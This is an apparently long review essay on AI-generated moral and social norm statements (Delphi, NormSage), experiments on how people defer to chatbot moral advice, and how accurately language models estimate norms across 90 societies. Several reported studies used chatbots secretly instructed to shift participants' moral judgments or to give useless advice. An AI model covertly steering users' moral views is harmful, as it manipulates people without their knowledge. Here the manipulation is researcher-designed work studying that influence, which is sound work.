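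### The comparison with opinion surveys

Jiang and colleagues' best reply to the objection that Delphi prescribes norms is to compare it to the World Values Survey. Since 1981, the social scientists who run the survey have asked thousands of people about their moral views and published the dominant answers by country. They would deny that they are promoting those answers. If reporting a moral opinion were the same as prescribing it, nobody could study moral opinion. Moving from "most people think this" to "everyone should do this" requires a further argument, and the Delphi team neither make that argument nor endorse using Delphi to decide what to do. They also point out that "normative" has two meanings. Philosophers use it to mean prescriptive, whereas social scientists often use it for whatever most people do. Smoking indoors, for example, was once normative only in the social scientists'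 sense.

The comparison shows that a system could describe moral opinion without prescribing, but Delphi leaves out the context that a survey provides. A survey table gives the country, the question and the percentages, while Delphi gives two or three words and the reader has to supply the rest. Jiang and colleagues write that its outputs "can be interpreted in a similar way" to survey results, which is true for someone who has read their paper. They also acknowledge that people tend to see an intention to communicate in model-generated text, and they list reporting a spread of opinions as future work.

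### Separate intuitions instead of a system

Builders of later norm generators chose a different defense. Ziems and colleagues say Delphi was designed to produce universal moral judgments, but describe the rules in their own Moral Integrity Corpus as "discrete intuitions and principles". On this view, "breaking the law is wrong" means that anyone who believes it will object to a chatbot that claims to smoke marijuana illegally. Other rules support the chatbot's reply, and nobody could follow every rule in the corpus, so it can hardly be a code of conduct. Fung and colleagues took the same position for NormSage. Ziems and colleagues also asked their workers about their politics and reported that most were liberal.

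Ziems and colleagues avoid a difficulty that Delphi faced, because they never set out to build a moral system. Talat and colleagues argued that conflicting judgments are fine in a description but make a moral system incoherent, and that the Delphi team was therefore in effect praising self-contradiction when it praised the diversity of its data. Jiang and colleagues answered that moral philosophers routinely begin with inconsistent intuitions and work toward consistent principles, but conceded that Delphi doesn't resolve conflicts in the way those philosophers require.

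A rule can prescribe without belonging to a consistent system. A sign reading "Keep off the grass" is an instruction even if the next park has a sign inviting people to sit on the grass. A researcher with the whole corpus open can see the conflicting rules together and read them as descriptions of what different people believe. Someone who sees only one generated rule reads that breaking the law is wrong, without the qualification "anyone who believes this", which appears only in the accompanying paper.

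### How the warning changed as it passed from paper to paper

Talat and colleagues claimed that a generated moral judgment is normative. Ziems and colleagues cited them in 2022 but changed the claim to one about how people might see such judgments, writing that the automatic generation of ethical judgments "could be seen as normative and authoritative". They seem to have added "authoritative" themselves. Fung and colleagues, whose NormSage paper builds on the corpus, then used the same words about generated norms. Delphi's builders similarly warned in their 2022 revision that people might turn such systems into a moral authority. In the journal version, Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi "certainly is not ready to serve as an authoritative guide" to everyday ethical decisions, and leave open whether a successor might be.

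The rewording changes what would count as a solution. If generated judgments are prescriptive by nature, a disclaimer can't help, and the remedy is to stop generating them. If the danger is that readers may see them as authoritative, the remedy is to tell readers they aren't, as the later teams did. The reworded warning is also a prediction about readers that experiments could test. Neither Ziems and colleagues nor Fung and colleagues tested it, since their raters scored the quality of the norms, not how much authority they would give them.

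### A check that mixes two questions

NormSage's statement about Indian hosts is closer to a report than Delphi's replies are, because it at least refers to a particular country. However, the system filters its norms by prompting GPT-3 to judge whether each one is "correct/acceptable", which mixes a question of fact with a question of value. The two questions have the same answer for most norms about food and greetings, which may be why the wording caused no obvious trouble. For other norms, the answers can differ. If the system proposed that people in some parts of Europe find it normal to avoid Roma neighbors, this could well be a true description, going by what Talat and colleagues report. But GPT-3 might output "no" because the norm is unacceptable, and the system would then discard it. If the system invented a harmless courtesy, such as Finns always bringing a host two loaves of bread,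 GPT-3 might output "yes" because the custom is unobjectionable, and the system would keep it. A collection filtered this way would make every society look kinder than it is, and its users would take it for a description even though value judgments had helped select its contents.

This is a prediction from the wording of the prompt, and GPT-3 may have interpreted "acceptable" as "accepted by people", in which case both words refer to facts. The human raters had a clearer, purely factual definition of "correct". If the people who labeled the norms in the test of the self-check used it too, some of GPT-3's mistakes there may have come from answering a different question. A simple fix would be to ask whether most people in the named group think one should behave this way, and to filter on that answer alone. Anyone who also wants to screen out objectionable norms could ask about that separately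 and record the answer, so that users can see what was removed and why.

### Dictionaries, field notes and etiquette manuals

Dictionaries, an older kind of writing about norms, show where both sides go wrong. Most modern lexicographers see their job as recording how people use words, and a dictionary contains hardly any sentences about what anyone ought to do. People still use dictionaries to settle arguments about what a word really means. So a text can be descriptive in both wording and intention and still have authority with its readers. The Delphi team's good intentions therefore can't guarantee how people will use Delphi.

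An anthropologist's notebook poses a problem for the critics, because it can contain prescriptive sentences without prescribing anything. It might include the line "One must not eat with the left hand" under a heading that gives the village, the date and the speaker's name. The wording is as prescriptive as anything Delphi produces, but the heading makes clear that the anthropologist is reporting a rule, not giving an order. The same line on a card in a canteen would be an instruction. Delphi returned "it's normal" for eating with the left hand in India, where people consider it unclean. An anthropologist who had recorded that answer could check it with the informant, but a Delphi user has no informant to ask.

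An etiquette manual could consist entirely of descriptions, such as "Guests arrive fifteen minutes after the stated time", and still give instructions, because readers buy it to find out what to do and its author knows this. NormSage's descriptive sentence about Indian hosts would likewise be advice in a travel guide.

It follows that neither the wording of a sentence nor the intention behind it settles whether the sentence prescribes, but wording still helps. Someone who hears "people in Jaipur hold that a host should offer twice" can reply, "That's true, and they're wrong." The same reply makes no sense for the bare sentence "a host should offer twice", because calling it true means accepting it. Naming the people who hold a norm therefore lets a reader believe the report and reject the norm. It also makes clear what kind of claim is being made. Delphi returned "you shouldn't" both for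 drinking coffee if you're Mormon and for drinking coffee if you're pregnant. Spelled out, the first answer reports a religious rule and the second gives medical advice, and a reader might have good reason to follow only one of them.

A description of a norm also has to name a group of the right size. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) cites a survey of more than 300 Indian villages on how landowners and laborers divide a crop. Nearly everyone within a village used the same terms, but the terms differed between villages, even where soil and rainfall were similar. A sentence beginning "people in India hold that" would hide these differences.

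Anagnou and Salge mainly ask whether groups of AI agents can have norms of their own, but their definition also helps with norm statements. They count a shared pattern of behavior as a norm only if the members of a group keep it going by how they react to one another, and if a similar group could have settled on a different pattern. Animals that all drink at the only water hole are not following a norm. Reactions work only if members have something at stake that others can affect, such as their reputation. They discuss experiments in which a language model gives up a correct answer after reading that several other participants chose a wrong one. Those participants are only lines in a prompt and can't reward or punish anybody. Anagnou and Salge call the model's conformity an "emulated regularity" because the model reproduces, from people's writing, a pattern that people maintained among themselves.

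When a person in a line says "that's rude" to someone who pushes in, the remark helps to maintain the norm because the offender cares what the others think. Delphi's "it's rude" resembles that reprimand, but Delphi isn't one of the people in the line. Taken alone, its output is more like an entry in an anthropologist's notebook, which favors the builders' side of the argument. But this holds only as long as nothing happens to anyone as a result. If a forum deletes the comments that Delphi calls rude, the people who wrote them have something to lose, and the output becomes part of how the forum enforces its norms, even though the wording hasn't changed.

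## Whether readers defer to the statements

No one has directly tested whether readers take generated norms as authoritative, but since late 2022 researchers have run similar experiments, giving people moral advice from chatbots and measuring how their judgments changed. People usually moved toward the advice, and they moved about as far when they thought it came from a chatbot as when they thought it came from a person they rated more highly. None of these experiments used norm statements, though, so the results may not apply to a sentence like "It is rude to interrupt."

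### Why a norm statement might press on its reader

A general statement such as "It is rude to interrupt" is harder to dispute than a friend's remark like "You were rude to Anna last night". You can ask the friend what she saw, or put the remark down to her mood. The general statement has no speaker to question and no particular occasion to argue about. A counterexample needn't refute it either, because it doesn't claim to hold every time. Someone who remembers a happy dinner at which everybody interrupted can treat the dinner as an exception.

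Studies of children provide some evidence that people turn general statements about groups into rules. Roberts, Gelman and Ho (2017) told children about two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks, who had different harmless habits, such as which berries they ate. Children, especially younger ones, often disapproved of a Hibble who did what Glerks do, though nobody had told them it was wrong. In a related study, the same researchers found that general wording was one of the cues that encouraged this disapproval. The effect may well be weaker in adults, who have met more exceptions.

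Adults also connect what is common with what is right. In a survey of 150 everyday behaviors in particular situations, *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* found a correlation of 0.84 between how common people thought a behavior was and how appropriate they rated it. Part of this must be because people do what they approve of, but the paper also allows for a "common-is-moral intuition", by which people approve of what is common. An experiment in *Generic learning mechanisms can drive social inferences* supports this second explanation. Participants read about an imaginary city and judged a behavior more acceptable to its inhabitants when a larger number of different people did it. That is a fairly reasonable inference about what the city accepts, but it is not a conclusion about how the reader should behave. *Why Do People (Not) Engage in Social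 Distancing?* proposes that people may have evolved to take the majority's conduct as a guide to what is moral because being on the minority side of a dispute was once dangerous.

A purely descriptive statement can change conduct too, sometimes in unwelcome ways. Schultz, Nolan and colleagues (2007) left notices at homes in a California town comparing each household's electricity use with the neighborhood average. Households above the average cut back, but those below it used more, which the researchers called a boomerang effect. The increase disappeared when the notices for households below the average also included a smiling face to show approval. NormSage's statement that Americans more commonly just let guests decline could similarly affect a host who usually offers twice. The statement contains no approval of offering once, but the host may still come to feel a second offer is excessive.

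A norm statement could also appeal to a reader who wants to stop deliberating. Choosing between two bad options is unpleasant, and any advice, good or bad, offers a way to end it. Most questions of manners are less painful than the dilemmas psychologists use, but a guest who can't tell whether to accept a third helping may still welcome a rule.

### Advice about a runaway trolley

Several of the experiments use a philosophers' puzzle in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch version, someone can divert it onto another track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop it is to push a stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people accept diverting the trolley and reject pushing the stranger.

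For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT two weeks after its release whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It produced arguments both for and against the sacrifice. They showed each of their American subjects one of six such answers, attributed it either to ChatGPT or to "a moral advisor", and then asked for the subject's own judgment. In the footbridge version, 63% approved of pushing the stranger after reading ChatGPT's argument for it, compared with 25% after reading its argument against. When subjects thought the same texts came from a moral advisor, the figures were 72% and 17%. Advice also shifted judgments in the switch version.

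Afterwards, 80% of subjects said that they would have made the same judgment without the advice. That figure could be accurate, because the 38-point gap for ChatGPT could arise if the advice changed the minds of an average of 19% of people in each group, close to the 20% who said they would have judged differently. There is better evidence that subjects underestimated the advice's influence: the judgments they thought they would have made without it still leaned toward whichever advice they had read. The researchers had assigned the advice at random, so these answers should have been about the same in both groups if people had discounted it correctly. Subjects also thought that others were more influenced than they were, estimating that only 67% of them would have made the same judgment without advice.

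ChatGPT's answers included arguments, which might have persuaded people on their merits. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) tested this in a larger experiment with 1,269 subjects, using only the footbridge version. They took one of ChatGPT's answers for pushing and one against. Some subjects read the whole answer, and others read only the sentence with the recommendation. As before, the researchers attributed the text to either ChatGPT or a moral advisor.

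| Source named | Argument included | Approved of pushing when advised to | Approved of pushing when advised not to |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% |

The direction of the advice made a very large difference. Neither removing the argument nor changing the name of the source made a statistically significant difference. Knowing that the adviser was a chatbot therefore gave subjects little protection, which matters for any plan to rely on AI labels.

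Subjects then rated the source's moral authority and the plausibility of its advice, each from 0 to 6. They gave ChatGPT 2.28 for authority and the moral advisor 2.91. They found ChatGPT's advice more plausible with an argument (3.95) than without one (3.29). But the more authoritative source and the more plausible advice had no greater effect on their judgments.

Krügel and colleagues conclude that people facing a dilemma take advice as an easy way out and find their reasons later. Among subjects who followed the advice, those who read an argument attributed to ChatGPT rated it more plausible than those who read the identical argument attributed to a moral advisor (4.31 versus 3.79). Perhaps people who couldn't justify their choice by the advisor's authority justified it by the quality of the argument instead. This explanation fits the ratings, but the experiment didn't measure whether anyone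 felt relieved.

The ratings are the clearest evidence that influence does not require perceived authority. Subjects rated ChatGPT's authority below the middle of the scale, but their approval of killing a man differed by 43 to 54 points depending on its advice. The experiment doesn't show that authority makes no difference, because the moral advisor also scored below the middle, so the comparison was between a source with little authority and one with slightly more. A priest or a trusted grandmother might have influenced people more than either did.

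### The people left out, and a comparison without advice

At the end of both experiments, the researchers asked subjects who had advised them and what the advice had been. They kept only the subjects who answered both questions correctly, a rule they had announced in advance. In 2023, this left 767 of 1,851 people, or 41%.

A rule like this can exaggerate the influence of advice. Suppose nobody reads the advice, 30 of every 100 people approve of pushing anyway, and everyone guesses at the end that the advice agreed with them. Of 100 people advised to push, only the 30 who approve will pass the check, and of 100 advised not to push, only the 70 who disapprove will pass. Everyone who remains will agree with the advice, even though none of them read it. The real distortion was surely much smaller, but the size of the effect in these two experiments is uncertain.

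The experiments also lacked a group that received no advice, so they can't show whether the advice to push or the advice not to push had the larger effect. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024), a study in Japan, included such a group. Without advice, 50.5% of 111 people approved of diverting the trolley and 22.5% approved of pushing the stranger. Another 1,814 people each answered one of four questions after reading advice written by GPT-4 and labeled as coming from either ChatGPT or an expert. In the switch version, people's answers shifted toward the advice, whether it was for or against diverting the trolley and whichever label it had. In the footbridge version, the advice had no detectable effect.

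Ikeda suggests that logical advice may not overcome the revulsion people feel at pushing someone to his death, or that Japanese participants may be especially resistant to this kind of persuasion. A third possibility is that the sample included many inattentive people, since Ikeda describes no exclusions like those of Krügel and colleagues. The comparison with the group that received no advice is weak because that group answered a separate survey three weeks earlier. But this can't explain the footbridge result, because the answers of people who read advice to push were also not significantly different from those of people who read advice not to push.

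Ikeda also asked people to choose between a male surgeon with 20 years of experience and a female surgeon with 30. Without advice, 21.6% chose the man. Advice to choose him raised that share, but advice to choose the woman changed little, perhaps because most people already preferred her. Another question offered 90,000 yen now or 100,000 yen in a year. An expert's advice worked in both directions, whereas ChatGPT's advice to take the money now had no effect. How far people follow advice seems to depend a good deal on what they would have chosen without it.

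### Everyday dilemmas

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, studied dilemmas closer to the situations that norm statements cover. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds that it would sell for $300 online. In their first study, 189 people in the UK read six such dilemmas, each with four sentences of advice favoring either the selfish or the generous option. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but half the participants believed that a philosophy PhD named Frederick Shields had written it.

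Selfish advice made people's answers about 13 points more selfish, on a 100-point scale, than generous advice did. Their answers showed no detectable difference based on whether they thought the advice came from a philosopher or a chatbot, although they rated the philosopher as more reliable (57.6 versus 51.1 out of 100). The researchers excluded only 13 of 202 people for failing an attention check, so selective exclusion is very unlikely to fully explain the influence of chatbots.

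Their second study tested whether a chatbot would be less persuasive after giving bad advice. The 490 participants first asked a program called AdviceAI their own questions. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give half of them useless answers. It told one person with lazy teammates, for example, to try daily interpretive dance and to keep three varieties of potted plants. Participants who got the useless answers rated the advice at −33 on a scale from −50 to 50, while the others rated it at 38. Both groups then read the same sensible-sounding advice about a dilemma they had already judged, and the earlier bad advice made no detectable difference to how much they changed their judgments.

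In the third study, 663 people read advice to take the selfish option. One group read good reasons for it. A second group read only a recommendation, followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma to fill the space. A third group read absurd reasons, including that fortune-telling squirrels had predicted that selling for more would make the seller a legend. The recommendation alone moved people about 7 points toward the selfish option, and good reasons did no better. The absurd reasons moved people about 7 points away from it. The researchers had not predicted this last result and advise caution about it.

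Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice "seems good enough" and, if it does, defer to it. They use "deference" to mean changing one's answer because the chatbot recommended something, which is weaker than treating the chatbot as an authority that can settle the question. Participants mostly rejected the idea that its recommendation was in itself a reason to change their answers. A bare recommendation might also change people's answers simply by making them reconsider an option they had dismissed, in which case even "defer" would be too strong.

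Other studies have found the same gap between trust and influence. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports that 6,896 people in 12 countries generally trusted human advisers more than AI ones, but tended to adjust their judgments toward the AI's advice. In four dissertation studies, Wolff found no meaningful difference in how much AI and human advisers persuaded people, including on everyday decisions. People who found the advice helpful were more likely to change their initial decisions.

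A rule of thumb, like the bare recommendation, gives no reasons. If Landes and colleagues are right, this does little to reduce readers' deference. A reader would probably dismiss an absurd norm, but could easily accept a false one that sounds reasonable, such as the imaginary Finnish custom of bringing a host two loaves of bread. People who check norm statements before release might be similarly inclined to accept them.

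### When a bare verdict is not enough

An experiment in Moscow found that giving reasons for an answer can matter. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) adapted Solomon Asch's studies, in which people often gave answers they could see were wrong after hearing a group agree on them. The researchers, who work at a laboratory of the Russian bank Sberbank, gave 165 people 18 trolley-type dilemmas. One group answered without outside influence. The others first heard answers from six actors on a video call, from a synthesized voice they believed was an AI system, or from the same voice with a sentence or two of philosophical justification. In 12 of the dilemmas, the answers they heard went against what most people would consider acceptable.

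On the researchers' index, where a lower score means more conformity, people who had heard the human group averaged 1.12, those who had heard the AI with reasons 1.23, and those who had heard the AI without reasons 1.56. The gap between the human group and the reasoning AI could easily be chance, but the AI without reasons was clearly weaker. (The paper says that the index uses the control group's answers as its reference point, though the scripted answers opposed them, so it isn't entirely clear how the index captures agreement with the script.)

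Participants also wrote their answers on a private form. In the human group, 56% of spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% for the AI that gave reasons. Many people apparently agreed with the human group aloud but disagreed on paper. The researchers infer that the AI that gave reasons had changed people's actual opinions. That is plausible, but people may also simply have written down what they had just said.

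The interviews afterwards help explain the difference. A participant who had heard the AI without reasons asked what an AI was going to do to anyone, and added, "A crowd might judge me." This agrees with Anagnou and Salge's point that reactions keep a norm going only among those who have something to lose. Several others in that group thought the system had not finished its training. By contrast, one participant who had heard the reasons thought the AI had moral principles built into it, and agreed that it knew more about morality than the participant did. Some readers, then, evidently do see the AI as an authority. However, the researchers selected these remarks and offer them only as illustrations.

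These results can be reconciled with those of Landes and colleagues. Selling a laptop for the higher price is a respectable option, so people accept a recommendation to do it as "good enough" without an explanation, but a verdict that most people find objectionable sounds like a malfunction until somebody defends it. If this is correct, unexplained norm statements have the most influence when they are close to what readers already find acceptable, and explaining a strange norm could make it more persuasive whether or not the norm exists. The experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this, including the country, the dilemmas and the use of a robotic voice.

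### Who changes their mind

Ikeda measured people's trust in AI and their "personal fear of invalidity", a tendency to find decisions difficult and to reconsider them later. Trust in AI did not predict whether people reported that advice had changed their answer. People with more fear of invalidity were more likely to report a change, whether the advice came from ChatGPT or an expert. But this fear explained very little of the variation between people, so it would be of little use for identifying susceptible readers.

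Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, looked at this more directly with 56 people aged 19 to 28 and 74 aged 65 to 83. Each participant judged the switch and footbridge dilemmas and then watched a recording of ChatGPT producing an argument against the judgment they had just made. About 32% reversed their judgment in the switch version and 37% in the footbridge version.

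Older people reversed more often than younger people, at 39% versus 23% in the switch version and 41% versus 32% in the footbridge version, but the overall age difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Older people did shift significantly further along the rating scale in the switch version. Among older participants, those with lower scores on most of the cognitive tests were more likely to reverse in the footbridge version. This pattern did not appear in the switch version or among younger participants. The effect of age is also hard to separate from that of familiarity, since 84% of the younger group had used a chatbot before and only 12% of the older group had.

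Neither trust in AI nor previous use of chatbots predicted who would reverse. People who had found the judgment difficult were more likely to reverse in both versions, and those with less confidence in their first answer were more likely to in the switch version. Tamura and colleagues had no group that heard the same arguments from a person, so they don't attribute the reversals to AI in particular. The procedure may also have added pressure, because an experimenter reminded participants of their earlier answer and had them read the counterargument aloud before answering again.

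The link with difficulty could arise because advice brings relief from a hard choice, or because people sensibly give more weight to another opinion when they are unsure of their own. Venerina and colleagues have some evidence against the relief explanation. Their participants' moods worsened during the task by about the same amount whether or not they heard anyone else's answers, and the three groups that heard answers reported similar mental effort. But this isn't a fair test, because most of the answers they heard were objectionable, and objectionable advice may bring little relief.

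### Whether the change lasts

Most of these experiments measured judgments within minutes of the advice. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, measured them two weeks later. In Hong Kong, 53 young adults rated the immorality of everyday misconduct, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, from 1 to 9. They then discussed four cases with a chatbot that was secretly instructed to change their rating, and four with one that kept to neutral topics.

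When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 immediately and was 6.81 two weeks later, among the 47 people who returned. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67, though only 26 people had given a rating low enough to be in this comparison. Ratings of the neutral cases hardly changed. Although the chatbot changed how bad people thought an act was, its effects on how severely they wanted to punish the offender were small and inconsistent.

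A weakness of the design is that the chatbot pushed ratings toward the middle, arguing for leniency when a person's first rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below. Extreme ratings tend to drift that way on a second measurement even without persuasion, while the neutral cases began near the middle and had less room to drift. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out drift as the explanation, but a comparison with equally extreme cases would have been more convincing. They also infer that participants didn't notice the attempt to influence them, because participants rated the two chatbots as equally likable and convincing, but asking them directly would have provided better evidence.

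### From advice to norm statements

The dilemmas in the trolley experiments are very different from everyday norms such as table manners. *Sidetracked by trolleys* argues that ordinary morality consists of many fairly specific rules and considerations, and that dilemmas about sacrificing people are a poor way to study it. "It is rude to interrupt" is one of those specific rules. The laptop and the promoted relative are better comparisons, but those experiments also gave people advice or arguments about a case they had to judge. Someone who reads a norm statement may have no decision to make, and has to work out whether the statement applies.

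This difference could make norm statements weaker or stronger than advice. A general sentence is easier to ignore because it isn't addressed to anyone. But people often read about manners because they are unsure of them. A traveler who doesn't know how Indian hosts behave, for example, has no earlier opinion to defend. Tamura and colleagues found more reversals among people who were unsure.

Perceived authority may also depend on where the sentence appears. In *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026) had 758 young people in Malaysia, nearly all students, imagine asking a chatbot about personal dilemmas. Those who saw chatbots as more independent, intelligent or likable also tended to see them as more capable of telling right from wrong. The survey can't show which impression came first, or whether anyone would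 act on the chatbot's advice. But it suggests that "It is rude to interrupt" could carry more weight in a friendly chatbot's reply than in a dataset row, which has no apparent personality.

An experiment on norm statements could also show whether readers who change their minds are right to do so. The dilemmas can't show this because they have no agreed answers, whereas a statement about what hosts in Jaipur expect is true or false. Researchers could first measure the hosts' expectations with Krupka and Weber's paid guessing task. They could then show readers elsewhere a mixture of true and false statements, some worded as "it is rude" and others as "most people in Jaipur find it rude", and compare these readers with others who saw no statement.

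It would be important to ask readers separately what they think people in Jaipur expect, what they think a host ought to do, and whom they would trust to settle the matter. If only their beliefs about Jaipur changed, they would be treating the statements as descriptions. If their views about how hosts in general should behave also changed, they would in practice be treating the statements as prescriptions, even if they would never name a chatbot as an authority on manners.

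## How accurate the statements are, and for which societies

Language models are very good at estimating what Americans on average find appropriate, but much worse at estimating how manners differ between societies. A norm statement can therefore be accurate about American opinion and still mislead a reader who is travelling to Finland or India.

### American manners

The best case for trusting a model comes from Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*. They combined 37 behaviors with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. Their human data came from 555 Americans, each of whom rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). They then prompted GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, to estimate the average American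 rating for every scenario. If a person or model gives ratings $x_k$ to $n$ scenarios whose true averages are $m_k$, the error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}|x_k-m_k|.$$

GPT-4.5's error was 0.68 points, smaller than that of any of the 555 participants. The participants could answer only in whole numbers, but GPT-4.5 still beat 553 of them when the researchers rounded its estimates. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which the researchers tested later in 2025, each beat at least 96% of participants after rounding.

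However, the models predicted the average rating, while the people gave their own. Suppose half of Americans rate kissing at the movies 3 and the other half rate it 7. The average is 5, so a model that outputs 5 has no error, while every honest participant is 2 points off, even those who know the country is split.

Strimling and colleagues argue that the comparison is still meaningful, because people who rate appropriateness are mostly reporting what they think the shared standard is. That is probably true of belching in church and less true of flirting in a bar. They suggest giving people the prediction task as well, which is roughly what Krupka and Weber's paid guessing method does. Their result shows that a model predicts average American opinion better than one American's own opinion does, but not that models are better than Americans at predicting what other Americans think.

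The models also made some of the same mistakes. Americans gave reading in church an average of 6.4, but GPT-4.5 estimated 2.7. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were also too low, while GPT-5 was too high. Strimling and colleagues suggest that people thought of hymns and prayers, whereas the models treated reading as a solitary activity that might disturb the service. All four models rated mumbling at the movies too low and kissing there too high. Across all the scenarios, the correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60, where 0 means unrelated errors.

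These correlations matter for any system in which one model checks another's norms. If GPT-4.5 wrote that it is rude to read in church, Claude Sonnet 4 might well approve the statement. But a second model would catch some errors. GPT-4.5's worst estimate was for waving to a friend in one's own room. It estimated 3.0, while people's actual rating was 7.7, and none of the other three models was off by much more than a point.

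### Ninety societies

Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) extended the test to 90 societies around the world in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*. The human ratings came from *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, in which 25,422 participants rated 150 scenarios on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Four models (GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) estimated each scenario's average rating in each society.

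Within a single society, the models were good at telling more acceptable scenarios from less acceptable ones, with average correlations of 0.83 to 0.87. But this is an easy test of cultural knowledge. Mälardalen University's summary of the survey, *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms* (2025), stresses that societies are much more alike than different. A model that gave the same 150 answers for every country could therefore score well in most of them.

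Eriksson and colleagues measured the differences in two ways. They first compared how widely the models' estimates and the real averages varied across the 90 societies. The models' spread was 43% to 49% of the real one, or 47% to 54% after correcting for sampling noise in the survey. If a society is 0.6 points more tolerant than average of arguing at a party, a model would typically place it less than 0.3 points above average, even if it got the direction right.

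The second measure tested whether the models got the direction right. For each scenario, the researchers correlated a model's estimates with the survey averages across societies, then averaged these correlations over the scenarios. The average correlation ranged from 0.23 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A correlation of this size is easier to judge as a bet. Pick two societies at random and ask the model which one is more tolerant of arguing at a party. If the estimates and the true averages both follow normal distributions, the chance that the model puts the two in the right order is

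$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}.$$

For $r=0.23$, the arcsine is 0.232. Dividing by $\pi$ gives 0.074, and adding 0.5 gives 0.574, so the model is right about 57% of the time. For $r=0.33$ it is right about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Correcting for noise in both the survey and the models' answers raises the best correlation to 0.40, at which the model would still be right only about 63% of the time. The model would do better on two societies that are far apart and worse on two that are close.

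The correlations behind these averages vary widely by behavior. GPT-5's was 0.62 for kissing, which means the right order about 71% of the time, and 0.07 for talking, barely better than guessing. All four models did best on behaviors that people consider vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest this is because people write more explicitly about cultural differences over vulgarity. Travel writing, for example, often warns about kissing in public but rarely describes a country's attitude to talking. Their explanation fits an assumption in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* that a model is more likely to accept a statement the more often people endorse it in the training text. The explanation is provisional because the survey covered only 15 behaviors.

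The survey's samples were not nationally representative, and on average 70% of a society's respondents were students. This probably isn't why the models did badly, since GPT-5 did hardly any better (0.30 instead of 0.28) when the prompt asked about university students and the researchers compared its answers with students' ratings alone. The differences between societies were also not too noisy to predict, since a model that knew every society's true average would have reached about 0.90. In *Same flavours, different taste buds*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2026) also found that a simple theory predicts much of the cultural variation in norms from the type of moral concern a behavior evokes and how sensitive each society is to it.

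In a smaller test, writing the prompt in the local language raised the correlations slightly, by 0.04 to 0.12. But no model recovered the differences between Algeria and Saudi Arabia in either English or Arabic.

Most norm statements don't name a society, so Eriksson and colleagues also had the models rate the scenarios without one. Three models gave answers closest to their own answers for the United States. Claude Opus 4.6's were closest to its answers for Australia, with the United States second. A chatbot's statement that it is rude to interrupt is therefore probably something like an estimate of the American norm. But the models' answers weren't especially close to Americans' own survey ratings. When the researchers ranked the 90 societies by how closely their survey ratings matched each model's answers, the United States came between 4th and 24th.

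### Places and periods

The models were less accurate about some regions than others. The table gives the correlation between a model's estimates and the survey within each society, averaged by region. "West" here includes all of Europe.

| Model | West | Latin America | Asia | Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
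| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.79 |

Errors tended to be larger in less developed societies, but those societies also tended to have more unusual norms, and their average ratings varied less from one scenario to the next. Allowing for these two differences removed most of the link between development and error, so a shortage of text from poorer countries may not be the main reason for the errors. The models may do worst where norms are most unusual, which is also where visitors most need help.

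*Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern for moral values. It compared models' estimates for 48 nations with survey answers from 90,802 people. The estimates were more accurate for Western societies and stereotyped other populations, especially in the Middle East. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the models underestimated the moral concerns of people in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia, and that they still did this for non-Western populations when the researchers used local languages. The models included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now old, but the gap between regions persists in the newer models in the table.

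Eriksson and colleagues also repeated the comparison with individuals, and the models' advantage mostly disappeared. Averaged over the 90 societies, GPT-5.4 came closer to the local average than 46% of respondents did, GPT-5 than 55%, Gemini 3.1 Pro than 58% and Claude Opus 4.6 than 82%. In the society where each model did worst, the figure was between 2% and 17%. The comparison still favors the models, because the respondents were again giving their own opinions. In such a society, one ordinary resident's opinion would usually be closer to the average view than the answer from any of these models.

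The models did poorly partly because they exaggerated. Within a society, their ratings varied 33% to 58% more across scenarios than people's did, so they tended to rate conduct as very inappropriate when people found it mildly inappropriate. On average, they also rated the scenarios as less acceptable than people did. Norm statements generated from these ratings would probably make most societies seem stricter than they are.

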